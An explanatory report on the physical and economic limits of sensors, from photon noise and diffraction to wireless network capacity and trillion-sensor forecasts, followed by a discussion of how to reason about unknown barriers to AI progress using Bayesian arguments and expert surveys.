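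Phone cameras suffer most because they are small. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) estimates that in a given exposure a phone collects at best a small fraction of the light that a large camera collects. It gives pixel widths of about 4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) for a large camera and 1.5 or less for a phone. In 2025 Samsung engineers described a 200-megapixel sensor with pixels only 0.5 micrometres wide (Kim, Kim and colleagues, *A 0.5μm Pixel-Pitch 200-Megapixel CMOS Image Sensor*). Such a pixel has 1/64 the area of a 4-micrometre one, so under the same light its signal-to-noise ratio is one-eighth as high.

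Phones can add neighbouring pixels together in dim light. Sony's first 200-megapixel phone sensor combines them in groups of 16, according to TechInsights' *Sony Launches First 200MP Smartphone Image Sensor, Challenging Samsung’s High-Resolution Lead* (2025). This quadruples the signal-to-noise ratio but reduces the picture to 12.5 megapixels.

### Diffraction

Light spreads out when it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens focuses a distant star to a small disc instead of a point. The disc's diameter is 2.44 times the wavelength times the f-number, which is the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening. For green light (0.55 micrometres) and a typical phone lens at f/1.8, the disc is 2.4 micrometres wide, so almost five of the smallest pixels fit across it.

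Smaller pixels can record more detail only up to the limit set by the lens. In green light, the lens blurs out any pattern of stripes that repeats more often than every 0.99 micrometres (the wavelength times the f-number). A sensor needs two pixels for each repeat, one for the light stripe and one for the dark, so pixels much smaller than 0.5 micrometres would record no extra detail. In June 2026, 0.5 micrometres was still the leading pixel size, according to TechInsights' *SmartSens Brings 0.5µm 200MP Smartphone Image Sensor to Market, Challenging Samsung* (2026). *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains that a camera can sometimes tell two points of light apart even when they fall on the same pixel, because each one also spreads light over the neighbouring pixels, but this takes a strong signal and careful calibration.

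A wider lens makes the disc smaller and collects more light, but it takes up more space. The same law applies to satellites. A telescope with a 2.4-metre mirror at a height of 500 kilometres can distinguish objects about 14 centimetres apart. Distinguishing objects 1 centimetre apart would require a mirror 34 metres wide.

Biologists can get round diffraction in some microscope images by making the fluorescent molecules in a cell light up a few at a time, so that their blurred discs don't overlap, and then calculating the centre of each disc. If the light spreads about 100 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) from the centre and the camera collects 1,000 photons, the error is about 100/√1000, or 3 nanometres. The method works because the experimenter controls when the molecules light up, which a photographer can't do with a distant car.

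### Heat and the standard quantum limit

Heat keeps the atoms and electrons in every sensor moving at random. In an electrical resistor, this motion creates a fluctuating voltage of √(4*kTRB*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature, *R* the resistance and *B* the range of frequencies that the sensor measures. For a million-ohm resistor at room temperature and a range of 10,000 hertz, the noise is about 13 millionths of a volt. Cooling the resistor from 300 to 3 kelvin would make the noise ten times smaller, as would measuring a hundred times more slowly. Laboratories can do both, but the refrigerator is too big for a phone, and a robot needs its measurements quickly.

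Quantum mechanics sets another limit for instruments that track an object's position. The best example is LIGO, a pair of American observatories that detect gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes send out. Each observatory bounces laser light between 40-kilogram mirrors at the ends of two 4-kilometre arms and watches for tiny changes in the arms' lengths. Jia, Xu and colleagues, in *Squeezing the quantum noise of a gravitational-wave detector below the standard quantum limit* (2024), derive the limit roughly as follows:

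- Suppose a measurement finds a mirror's position to within Δ*x*. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, it disturbs the mirror's momentum by at least ħ/(2Δ*x*), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant.
- After a time *t*, a mirror of mass *m* will have moved unpredictably by ħ*t*/(2*m*Δ*x*). A more precise first measurement therefore makes the next position less predictable.
- The best compromise makes the two errors equal, at Δ*x* = √(ħ*t*/2*m*).

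For a 40-kilogram mirror and a hundredth of a second, this standard quantum limit is about 10<sup>−19</sup> metres, less than a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. A brighter laser doesn't help because, as *Gravitational Wave Detection by Interferometry (Ground and Space)* (2011) explains, more light reduces the photon noise but also pushes on the mirrors more unevenly.

The derivation treats the two errors as independent, and LIGO's engineers got below the limit by correlating them. They inject "squeezed" light, which fluctuates less than ordinary light in one property and more in another. Low-frequency measurements need light that pushes steadily on the mirrors, and high-frequency measurements need light whose waves arrive with steady timing, so a 300-metre filter cavity adjusts the squeezing to suit each frequency. Between 35 and 75 hertz, the quantum noise fell below the standard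 quantum limit by up to 3 decibels (about 30%). An earlier experiment without the cavity also got below the limit, but only by increasing the noise at other frequencies.

Heisenberg's principle still holds, because squeezing only moves the uncertainty to where it does less harm, but the standard quantum limit turned out to restrict only one method of measurement. At these frequencies, other noise is now about twice the quantum noise, so removing the remaining quantum noise completely would reduce the total by only about a tenth. The main sources of the other noise include heat moving the mirrors' surfaces and suspensions, and ground vibrations, according to *Macroscopic quantum mechanics in gravitational-wave observatories and beyond* (2022). *Broadband reduction of quantum radiation pressure noise via squeezed light injection* (2018) describes a much smaller room-temperature device in which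 heat also dominated. That device came within a factor of five of its own quantum limit.

### What averaging and computation can recover

If many sensors measure the same thing and their errors are independent, the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of sensors. If a hundred cheap thermometers each have a random error of 1 degree, their average has a random error of 0.1 degrees. But if the factory set them all half a degree too high, the average will also be half a degree too high, no matter how many thermometers are added.

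*TSensors and Exponential Abundance* (Whalley, 2017) describes a Princeton presentation on using AI to get accurate information from large arrays of inaccurate sensors. This can work when the program has a model of the errors, or can build one by comparing the sensors' readings with those of a few accurate instruments. A program can also combine several photographs of the same scene, which together capture more photons than one.

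A program can't recover information that never reached the sensors, but it can make a plausible guess from other images. Sony's phone sensor has a built-in AI system for reconstructing fine textures. This may be harmless for grass or brickwork, but with a distant number plate, a program of this kind could produce sharp, readable digits that are wrong.

### Drift and calibration

A sensor's readings also drift as its parts age, warm up or get dirty, even if the thing it measures stays the same. This drift often limits cheap sensors well before photon noise or quantum effects do.

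Whalley compares two motion sensors made for different markets. An older Honeywell model for defence and industry cost $10,000 and filled 540 cubic centimetres. A Fairchild model for phones cost $1, filled a hundredth of a cubic centimetre and used about 4,300 times less power per axis. But the gyroscopes in both, which measure turning, had the same bias stability of 10 degrees an hour. A robot that relied on such a gyroscope alone, with its error building up steadily at that rate, would end up about 300 metres to one side of its intended path after walking for an hour at 1 metre a second.

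The gyroscopes in airliners are much more expensive and drift about a thousand times less than 10 degrees an hour, so that rate isn't a physical limit. Most machines correct for this drift with satellite positioning or a camera. Chemical sensors are harder to correct, because somebody may have to expose them to a gas of known concentration.

Recalibrating a large number of sensors is very expensive, even if each one is cheap to recalibrate. If a technician needs 15 minutes to check each sensor once a year, a million sensors would keep about 140 technicians busy full time, and a trillion would need about 140 million. Neighbouring sensors can check one another automatically, but this doesn't reveal a drift that they all share.

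### Touch sensors

Robots need touch for jobs in which the hand works out of sight. A touch sensor has to survive repeated contact with the things it measures, and one for general use would also have to be dense and cheap.

The density of measuring points is no longer the main difficulty for touch sensors. In a design called GelSight, a small camera photographs the back of a soft gel pad. An object pressing on the pad dents it, and a program calculates the dent's shape from the shading. A one-megapixel camera behind a pad of 2 square centimetres provides a measuring point about every 14 micrometres. That is far denser than the receptors in a human fingertip, which number about 1,000. Sensitivity has also improved. In late 2024, Meta announced an artificial fingertip that it said could detect a force of a thousandth of a newton, the weight of a tenth of a gram. The robot maker Figure said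 in October 2025 that the fingertips of its new humanoid could detect about three grams.

But a camera taking 60 pictures a second is too slow to follow the vibrations of an object starting to slip, which can reach hundreds of cycles a second. The camera also needs room behind the pad. A thin sheet of pressure-sensitive material fits in more places. With 32 wires running across the sheet and 32 running down it, a computer can read all 1,024 crossing points. However, bending can break the wires, and soft materials slowly deform under a steady load, so the readings drift.

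Touch pads wear out with use, as robot hands do. On a busy package sorter, a pad that lasted 100,000 grasps would need replacing every eight days, which might be acceptable if a new one cost $10 and needed no calibration.

The main obstacle to covering a whole robot with touch sensors is cost. At one sensor per square centimetre, 1.7 square metres of skin (about an adult's worth) would need 17,000 sensors. Before wiring, they would cost $17,000 at $1 each, or $850 at 5 cents each. Whalley lists robot skin among the uses for printed electronics and reports printed tags costing as little as 5 cents, but judges that fully printed sensors need more work. No known law of physics prevents a touch sensor from being dense, durable and cheap at once, so the bottleneck is in engineering.

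### The energy budget of a wireless sensor

A common coin cell stores 0.225 amp-hours at 3 volts, or about 2,430 joules. If the battery doesn't lose charge by itself, it can run a sensor node (one device in a network) for 7.7 years at an average of 10 microwatts (millionths of a watt).

In *Smart Dust* (2001), Warneke, Last and colleagues at Berkeley worked out how such a device should use its energy. The table gives their estimates and adds a simple radio that draws 10 milliwatts while sending a million bits a second. A nanojoule is a billionth of a joule.

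| Operation | Energy (nanojoules) |
|---|---|
| One computing instruction, design goal | under 0.001 |
| One instruction on a low-power processor of 2001 | 0.022 |
| Receiving one bit by light | 0.1 |
| Taking one sensor reading | 1 |
| Sending one bit by light | 1 |
| Sending one bit by radio | 10 |

Because sending data takes so much more energy than computing, a device should usually process its readings before sending them. Suppose a vibration sensor on a bridge takes 100 readings a second of 16 bits each. Sending them all by radio takes 16 microwatts. If the device instead runs 1,000 instructions on each reading and sends only a short summary every minute, it needs about 2.3 microwatts in total, even with the 2001 processor.

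In practice, the radio also uses energy to start up and listen for a reply. If each message keeps a 10-milliwatt radio on for 5 thousandths of a second, and the rest of the device draws 2 microwatts, the coin cell lasts as follows:

| One message every | Average power (microwatts) | Battery life |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 52 | 1.5 years |
| 10 seconds | 7 | 11 years |
| Minute | 2.8 | 27 years |

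The cell itself would probably deteriorate before 27 years were up, so sending even fewer messages would gain little.

Radios could in principle use far less energy. At room temperature, a receiver needs at least 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules per bit to pick out a signal from thermal noise, the same as Landauer's limit for erasing a bit. At 2.4 gigahertz, a common radio frequency, a small antenna catches about a hundred-millionth of the energy from a transmitter 100 metres away that broadcasts in all directions, so the transmitter must send at least 0.0003 nanojoules per bit. The radio in the table uses about 30,000 times as much, mostly to run its circuits and to allow for walls and interference.

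A device can also collect energy from its surroundings. Warneke and colleagues estimated that a square millimetre of solar cell collects about 1 joule a day in sunlight but only 0.001 to 0.01 joules indoors. At those rates, a cell of 1 square centimetre would supply an average of about 1,200 microwatts outdoors and 1.2 to 12 microwatts indoors. Better cells collect more, but open ground receives only about 17 joules of sunlight per square millimetre a day, which limits how much any cell can collect.

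### Why capacity per node shrinks

Radio devices in the same area also have to share the airwaves. *The Capacity of Wireless Networks* (Gupta and Kumar, 2000) studies a network without cables or base stations. Its *n* devices are scattered at random over one square metre (the result scales to any area), and each sends messages to another device chosen at random. A device can transmit *W* bits a second, and messages pass from device to device until they arrive.

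- If each transmission has a range *r*, a message travelling a distance *L* needs about *L*/*r* hops.
- Each transmission forces nearby devices to stay silent over an area of about *r*<sup>2</sup>, so there is room for about 1/*r*<sup>2</sup> transmissions at once.
- Each device can therefore send about *W*/(*nrL*) bits a second of its own. Short hops are best, because halving the range doubles the number of hops but makes room for four times as many transmissions.
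- If the range gets too short, the network breaks into separate pieces. The shortest range that keeps it connected is about √(ln *n*/π*n*).

Substituting that range gives each device a capacity proportional to *W*/√(*n* log *n*). The table uses a *W* of 1 million bits a second and ignores constant factors, so only its trend is meaningful.

| Devices | Bits per second for each | Bits per second in total |
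|---|---|---|
| 100 | 47,000 | 4.7 million |
| 10,000 | 3,300 | 33 million |
| 1,000,000 | 270 | 270 million |

As a radio network grows, its total capacity rises but each device's share falls. Dividing the radio channel into several smaller ones doesn't change this. Adding devices that only relay messages helps, but it takes a lot of them. A network of 100 devices would need almost 4,500 relays to give each device five times as much capacity, according to Gupta and Kumar's formula.

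They suggest cheaper solutions. If devices talk only to their neighbours, capacity per device does not shrink. Designers can also connect base stations by cable, as mobile phone companies do. Many sensors need little capacity. A thermometer that sends 16 bits a minute would be well within its share even in a network of a million devices.

### Cooperation and the limit from physics

Gupta and Kumar assumed that a receiver treats every signal except the intended one as noise. In 2007 Özgür, Lévêque and Tse dropped that assumption in *Hierarchical Cooperation Achieves Optimal Capacity Scaling in Ad Hoc Networks*. Suppose two devices transmit the numbers *x* and *y* at the same moment. One receiver picks up *x* + *y* and another picks up *x* − *y*. Neither can recover a number alone, but if they share their readings, they can use the interference to recover both numbers, since half the sum of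 the readings is *x* and half the difference is *y*.

Their scheme does this with large groups. A device first distributes its bits among its neighbours, which transmit them simultaneously to a distant group. The members of that group then pass what they received to the intended device, which solves the equations. The local sharing could use up most of the capacity, so each group organises it the same way, using smaller groups within it.

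If a scheme's total capacity grows in proportion to *n<sup>b</sup>*, adding a level raises the exponent from *b* to 1/(2 − *b*). The exponent is 0 when devices take turns, and successive levels raise it to 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, as close to 1 as the designer likes. At 1, each device would keep the same capacity however many others joined. These gains apply to a fixed area that gets more crowded. If the network instead spreads over more land and signals fade quickly with distance, passing messages between neighbours is still the best method.

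The proof also assumes that the timing of the waves between each pair of devices is random and independent of every other pair. Maxwell's equations, which describe radio waves, don't allow this for an unlimited number of devices. When too many devices share an area, some receivers pick up nearly the same mixture of signals. If one receives *x* + *y* and another receives *x* + 1.001*y*, a little noise makes it impossible to work out *x* and *y*.

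Lee and Chung (2010), in *Capacity Scaling of Wireless Ad Hoc Networks*, calculated that when devices are in direct view of one another, total capacity grows in proportion to the number of devices or to the width of the network divided by the wavelength, whichever is smaller. The reason, given in *On Landau's eigenvalue theorem and information cut-sets* (2014), is that the number of independent signals that waves can carry out of a region depends on the size of its boundary, not the space inside it.

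| Devices | Width of area | Radio frequency | Width ÷ wavelength | Does physics limit growth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 metres | 300 megahertz | 100 | No |
| 10,000 | 1 kilometre | 300 megahertz | 1,000 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1 kilometre | 3 gigahertz | 10,000 | No |

At a given frequency, this limit is a true technical barrier, because no method of sharing the airwaves can get past it. Engineers can raise the limit by using higher frequencies, but these pass less easily through walls and need antennas that concentrate the signal. A network of coin-cell sensors would probably run out of energy long before it reached the limit, because cooperation requires precise timing and extra transmissions.

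### Smart dust

In the late 1990s, Berkeley's Smart Dust project set out to fit a sensor, computer, transmitter and power supply into about a cubic millimetre. In *Next Century Challenges*, Kahn, Katz and Pister (1999) were confident they could fit these parts into a few cubic millimetres, and imagined devices light enough to float on air currents for hours or days.

Energy was the main constraint. A cubic millimetre of the best battery held about 1 joule, enough to supply roughly 10 microwatts for a day. Radios then needed several thousand microwatts while running, so the project used light instead. A tiny arrangement of mirrors could send data by reflecting or not reflecting a laser beam from a base station, so the device did not have to produce light. Because of diffraction, a device a millimetre wide can aim light in a narrow beam, whereas an equally narrow radio beam at 1 gigahertz would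 need an antenna about 100 metres across. But light requires a clear view, and Warneke and colleagues admitted that a device under a leaf or in a pocket can hardly communicate this way.

By 2001 they had a working device of 63 cubic millimetres, powered by a hearing-aid battery. It sent random numbers instead of sensor readings. Its control chip, at 0.078 cubic millimetres, was already much smaller than the target, but it drew 17 microwatts, enough to empty a one-joule battery in 16 hours.

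The size goal proved achievable. In 2018 engineers at the University of Michigan presented a temperature-sensing device, including a processor, that measured 0.3 millimetres on each side. It ran on external light and lost its data when the light went off. There has been much less progress towards scattering such devices in large numbers, although ordinary wireless sensors the size of a coin or a matchbox are now common.

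### The trillion sensors

Around 2013, many people in the industry expected the number of sensors to grow greatly. Hewlett-Packard called in 2010 for one to ten trillion of them to serve as a nervous system for the Earth, according to *Here there be dragons, a pre-roadmap construct for IoT service infrastructure*. Design World announced a 2013 summit at Stanford to prepare for a trillion-sensor market by 2023. Bogue (2014), in *Towards the trillion sensors market*, reported serious debate about whether sales could reach a trillion a year within a decade. Whalley cites General Electric's plans for 10 trillion printed pollution sensors for 2025 and Hitachi's estimate that monitoring disasters and infrastructure would require 1.4 trillion sensors by then.

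IoT Analytics (2026), a market research firm, counted 21.1 billion connected devices at the end of 2025. This is not a count of sensors, because a device can contain several and many sensors are not connected to anything. But these devices would need to contain an average of 47 sensors each to reach a total of a trillion. In *IoTエッジデバイスを支えるセンサー業界の今後*, 樋崎 and 大塚 reported that about 40 billion sensors shipped in the 2017 fiscal year, and thought the market was developing much as the trillion-sensor roadmap had predicted. Shipments would have had to grow by 71% every year to reach a trillion a year by 2023, whereas the number of connected devices grew by 13% in 2025.

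Physical limits do not explain why the trillion sensors have not appeared. Photon noise and the standard quantum limit, for example, are irrelevant to a device that measures soil moisture. The network capacity the sensors would need depends on how much data they send. Hewlett-Packard thought they would need a thousand times the internet capacity of 2010, but if each sent 100 bits a minute, the total would be 1.7 trillion bits a second, less than 1% of today's internet traffic.

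Cost was a much bigger obstacle. *Here there be dragons* puts the target price at $1 per sensor, but adds $15 to build each one into a working system. A trillion would then cost $16 trillion, about 50 times IoT Analytics' figure of $324 billion for the business market for connected devices in 2025. Maintenance would add to this. If each sensor had its own coin cell lasting 7.7 years, people would have to replace about 350 million batteries a day.

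A sensor's price also has to be lower than the value of the information it provides. Suppose a spoilage sensor on a $2 carton of milk saves one carton in ten from being thrown away too early. The sensor is then worth 20 cents per carton, so it could be profitable at 5 cents but not at $1. Many of the large forecasts started from how many sensors the world could use, such as trillions on food packages, without establishing that anyone would pay for them.

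Demand is likely to matter even more as prices fall. IoT Business News' *State of IoT 2025* (2025) reports that IoT Analytics expects 39 billion connected devices in 2030 and slower growth after that, because fewer of the remaining unconnected devices will be worth connecting. The firm's 2018 forecast for 2025 was only about 2% too high.

Some of the missing sensors may just need more time to reach the market. New sensors have taken more than 30 years on average to get from discovery to full commercial use, according to research that the summit's chairman, Janusz Bryzek, cited in Power Systems Design. At that pace, a pollution sensor discovered in 2013 would reach full commercial use in the 2040s. Bryzek hoped a shared roadmap would shorten this.

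## How much does the absence of a known barrier tell us about the future?

The people who forecast a trillion sensors were right that no law of physics stood in the way, but the sensors did not appear. A forecaster who knows of no barrier can still be wrong, because there may be a barrier that nobody has noticed or progress may be slow for other reasons.

### The argument from ignorance

Philosophers call it an argument from ignorance when someone concludes that a thing doesn't exist because nobody has found it. Textbooks have treated this as a fallacy since John Locke, but the psychologists Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir point out that scientists routinely draw conclusions from negative evidence. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely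 the search was to find the thing if it existed. Someone who looks in the fridge and sees no milk can be fairly sure there is none, but looking won't show whether there are bacteria, which are too small to see.

Suppose a person starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of a technical barrier to some ability. Of 1,000 possible worlds, 300 then contain the barrier. If people notice such barriers in advance half the time, the barrier is unknown in 150 of those 300 worlds. Adding the 700 worlds without a barrier gives 850 in which no barrier is known, so a person who knows of none should put the chance of one at 150/850, or about 18%. If people notice such barriers only one time in ten, the barrier is unknown in 270 of the 300 worlds, and the chance is 270/970, or about 28%.

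Bayes' rule gives the same result for any starting probability *p* and any chance *d* of noticing the barrier in advance:

P(barrier, given that none is known) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Chance of noticing a barrier in advance | Chance that one exists when none is known |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The chance of noticing a barrier before reaching it varies greatly between fields. Physicists can calculate limits such as diffraction in advance, so they would probably notice most barriers of that kind. But if a scaling law for language models fails above some size, nobody will find out until somebody trains a model that large. The lack of a known barrier is therefore much better evidence that none exists for sensors than for machine learning.

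More searching helps only if the searches differ. If five teams each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a barrier, all five will miss it one time in 32, so when none of them finds one, the 30% probability that a barrier exists falls to 1.3%. But if the teams train similar models on similar text, they may all miss the same barrier, and the probability is closer to 18%.

### The same argument in reverse

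Eva and Hartmann (2017) prove in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against* that failing to find a good argument for a claim should lower a person's belief in it under certain conditions. The person must be unsure how many good arguments exist. A larger number must make the claim more likely to be true and a failed search less likely. The search result must bear on the claim only as evidence about that number.

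They also discuss the main objection, that the argument works equally well in reverse. Nobody has either shown that a barrier to general intelligence exists or ruled one out, and considering only one of these facts leaves out relevant evidence.

The second fact, that nobody has yet built a machine with the ability, can change the answer, because such a machine would be the clearest proof that no barrier exists. Suppose there would be a 20% chance of such a machine by now if nothing stood in the way. Its absence then rules out 140 of the 700 worlds without a barrier, leaving 560. If people notice barriers half the time, the chance of a barrier is now 150/710, or 21%. If they notice one in ten, it is 270/830, or 33%, higher than the 30% at the start. So when an ability is still missing and barriers to it would be hard to see, a person who knows of no barrier may still have slightly more reason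 than before to suspect one.

An observation and its opposite also can't both be evidence for the same claim. *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay on probability, gives the example of Earl Warren, a Californian politician who supported interning Japanese-Americans in 1942. When told that they had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all. But if sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence must be at least weak evidence against one. Critics who take every AI breakthrough as a sign that a barrier must be close make the same mistake, as do optimists who take every failure as a sign that success must be close.

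### Adding up obstacles

A long list of obstacles can make progress look more or less likely than it is. Suppose an analyst gives each of five independent obstacles a 10% chance of halting progress. Each one looks minor, but the chance that at least one halts progress is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41%.

That calculation assumes that nobody can get round a real obstacle. If researchers found a way round four times out of five, each obstacle would have only a 2% chance of halting progress, and the chance that at least one of the five would do so would be about 10%. The total would also be lower if the obstacles tended to occur together, for example because they all depended on investors losing interest. It would be higher if the list included obstacles that nobody has thought of yet. The total therefore depends more on these assumptions than on the 10% figures.

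The best-worked example of multiplying steps is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and list ten things that must all happen first:

| Step | Chance, if the earlier steps succeed |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
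| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for each human equivalent | 16% |
| Good, cheap robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". An average of 58% per step gives 0.4%, and even 80% per step would give only 11%. They say such a result would be too low if the forecaster overlooked other routes to the goal, or estimated each step as things stand today instead of assuming that all the earlier steps had succeeded.

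They believe they avoided both, but readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were less sure. A commenter in the discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* questioned the 40% step. The commenter argued that people learn most physical skills within ten years, so an AI that learned no faster could still be ready in time if it started by 2033. Developers could then copy what it had learned to other machines. If that is right, the step isn't necessary, and removing it raises the result to 1%. Another commenter pointed out that cheap AI and mass production of chips tend to go together. The reply was that the 46% already allowed for this and would otherwise have been much lower.

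The 16% depends heavily on a disputed estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put it at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup>, at least 10,000 times Merkle's upper bound. With a figure like Merkle's, the running cost would be a much smaller problem.

### What each ground can support

People who say no barrier is known rely on the example of the brain, past trends, lists of obstacles, or insiders' reports. Each kind of evidence can reveal some kinds of barrier and miss others.

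| Ground | Good evidence against | Poor evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| The brain | A law of physics that forbids human-level ability | Limits of a particular method, high cost, or limits above the human level |
| Trends | A sudden halt in the next year or two | A shortage that gets worse as the trend continues |
| Lists of obstacles | Limits that follow from known physics or mathematics | Limits that appear only in experiments |
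| Insiders | A halt that would already show in unreleased models | Anything several years away, or anything the company keeps secret |

Trends often outlast the methods behind them. When one method stalls, researchers have a strong incentive to find another, and companies spend to keep up with a pace that their competitors expect to match. Chipmakers found other ways to improve performance after clock speeds stopped rising. A trend breaks when an input it needs can't grow, or when its measure nears a maximum. A model that scores 95% on a test can't gain another ten points, however much it improves.

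If nothing is known about a trend except that it has lasted *t* years, one rule of thumb gives it a *t*/(*t* + *x*) chance of lasting another *x* years. The largest training runs grew rapidly for the 15 years to 2025, so the rule gives a 75% chance of five more years at the same pace. But the supply of chips is also known to be growing too slowly to sustain that pace, so 75% is far too high.

Over short periods, extrapolation has worked fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people who predicted that year's results. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their median forecasts were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. The forecasters were mostly junior people recruited through social media and a newsletter about AI, and their median date for machines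 that beat people at every cognitive task was 2030. Being right about one year's benchmarks is some evidence for their view of the trend, but little evidence about whether the trend will last until 2030.

### What insiders know, and what they disclose

Insiders can have a real advantage because they see unreleased models. In January 2025, the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, and gave a timeline of a year to a year and a half. That June, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, said AI was very far from contributing anything serious on any of them.

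The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that in August and September 2025, 277 experts gave a median 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the problems by 2027, and a 60% chance by 2040. Those with high forecasts often cited the DeepMind statement. Those with low forecasts tended to ignore or dismiss what companies said, and many argued that language models were fundamentally incapable of such work. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution a year later, and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

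A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens, and some experts gave low numbers because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But the argument that the architecture could not do it was wrong. The DeepMind statement was nearly right about the date, although a competitor published first.

Insiders also make honest mistakes, like the programmers in METR's 2025 trial who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. When METR (2026) later surveyed people on the value of AI tools, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they had results like that in mind.

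Even an insider who sees a problem may not disclose it. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of noticing a barrier but would announce it only 40% of the time. The public then has a 20% chance of hearing about it, so hearing nothing lowers the 30% in the first example to 26% instead of 18%. Similarly, outsiders saw the figures for the flat years of OpenAI's pretraining only in November 2026, and a barrier would have stayed hidden just as long.

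### Who gains from being believed

A statement is weak evidence if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose the head of an AI company would say "there is no wall" 99% of the time if there were none, and 95% of the time if there were one. A listener who thought there was a 30% chance of a wall should lower that to 29% after hearing the statement. Such statements help a company raise money, hire staff and win political support. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the American government has made itself the "chief enabler" of its companies' race to AGI, through investment, executive action and a lack of regulation.

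Claims deserve more weight when they go against the speaker's interest. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said their employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories, who include Kaplan and Pachocki, asked the American government to support tools for deliberately slowing it. This request does not obviously serve their employers' commercial interests, though calling a product dangerously powerful can also impress investors.

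People also choose where to work partly because of what they believe. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, warns that people who work on AGI are likely to be those who expect it soon. Tech Brew (2025) reports on a survey in which researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. The researchers who ran the survey complained that the range of researchers' views was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

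Critics have interests too. LeCun and Sutskever run companies whose value depends partly on language models not being enough. Academics can't afford the largest training runs, so they have reason to hope that progress will come from something else. Good Judgment sells the predictions of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, and its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes reports that AI will soon match them. But readers needn't trust the company on its complaint that a blog post left out qualifications found in the full report, because they can easily compare the two.

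### What surveys of experts found

Three surveys are especially useful because their samples and questions are known. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published in leading conferences and journals. AAAI (2025) is a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) comes from a panel that answers new questions every month.

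| Survey | Date | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers | When could unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply? | Even chance by 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Same survey | When could machines do every occupation better and more cheaply? | Even chance by 2116 |
| AAAI | March 2025 | Up to 475, mostly academics | Will scaling up current AI approaches yield AGI? | 76% say "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
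| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists? | 80% chance and, if so, a median date of 2050 |

The forecasts in the first two rows differ by 69 years, even though an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. AI Impacts asked different people each question. The gap shows how much a forecast can depend on wording, and it is larger than most disagreements between optimists and sceptics.

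In the AAAI survey, 67% of respondents were academics and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder, and 19% worked for companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. The 76% may therefore describe the views of well under 475 people, and people with strong opinions on AGI were probably more likely to answer.

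The survey question was about "current AI approaches", but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported it as a question about large language models and called the mostly academic respondents "industry experts". Respondents may also have disagreed about what counted as a current approach, because models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length had only just appeared.

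The 2026 panel used a stricter definition of AGI than most. A system on the market must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median date of 2050 applies only if the panel comes to agree before 2100. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These experts mostly doubt that anything will rule out AGI this century, but their dates range over decades.

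The panel's forecasts soon became outdated. METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes four times in five, was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts also gave all their answers before the mathematical proofs of the autumn.

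Some smaller groups have since moved their dates much closer. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports on forecasters who now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasters follow AI more closely than most of the panel, but they are few and are not a random sample.

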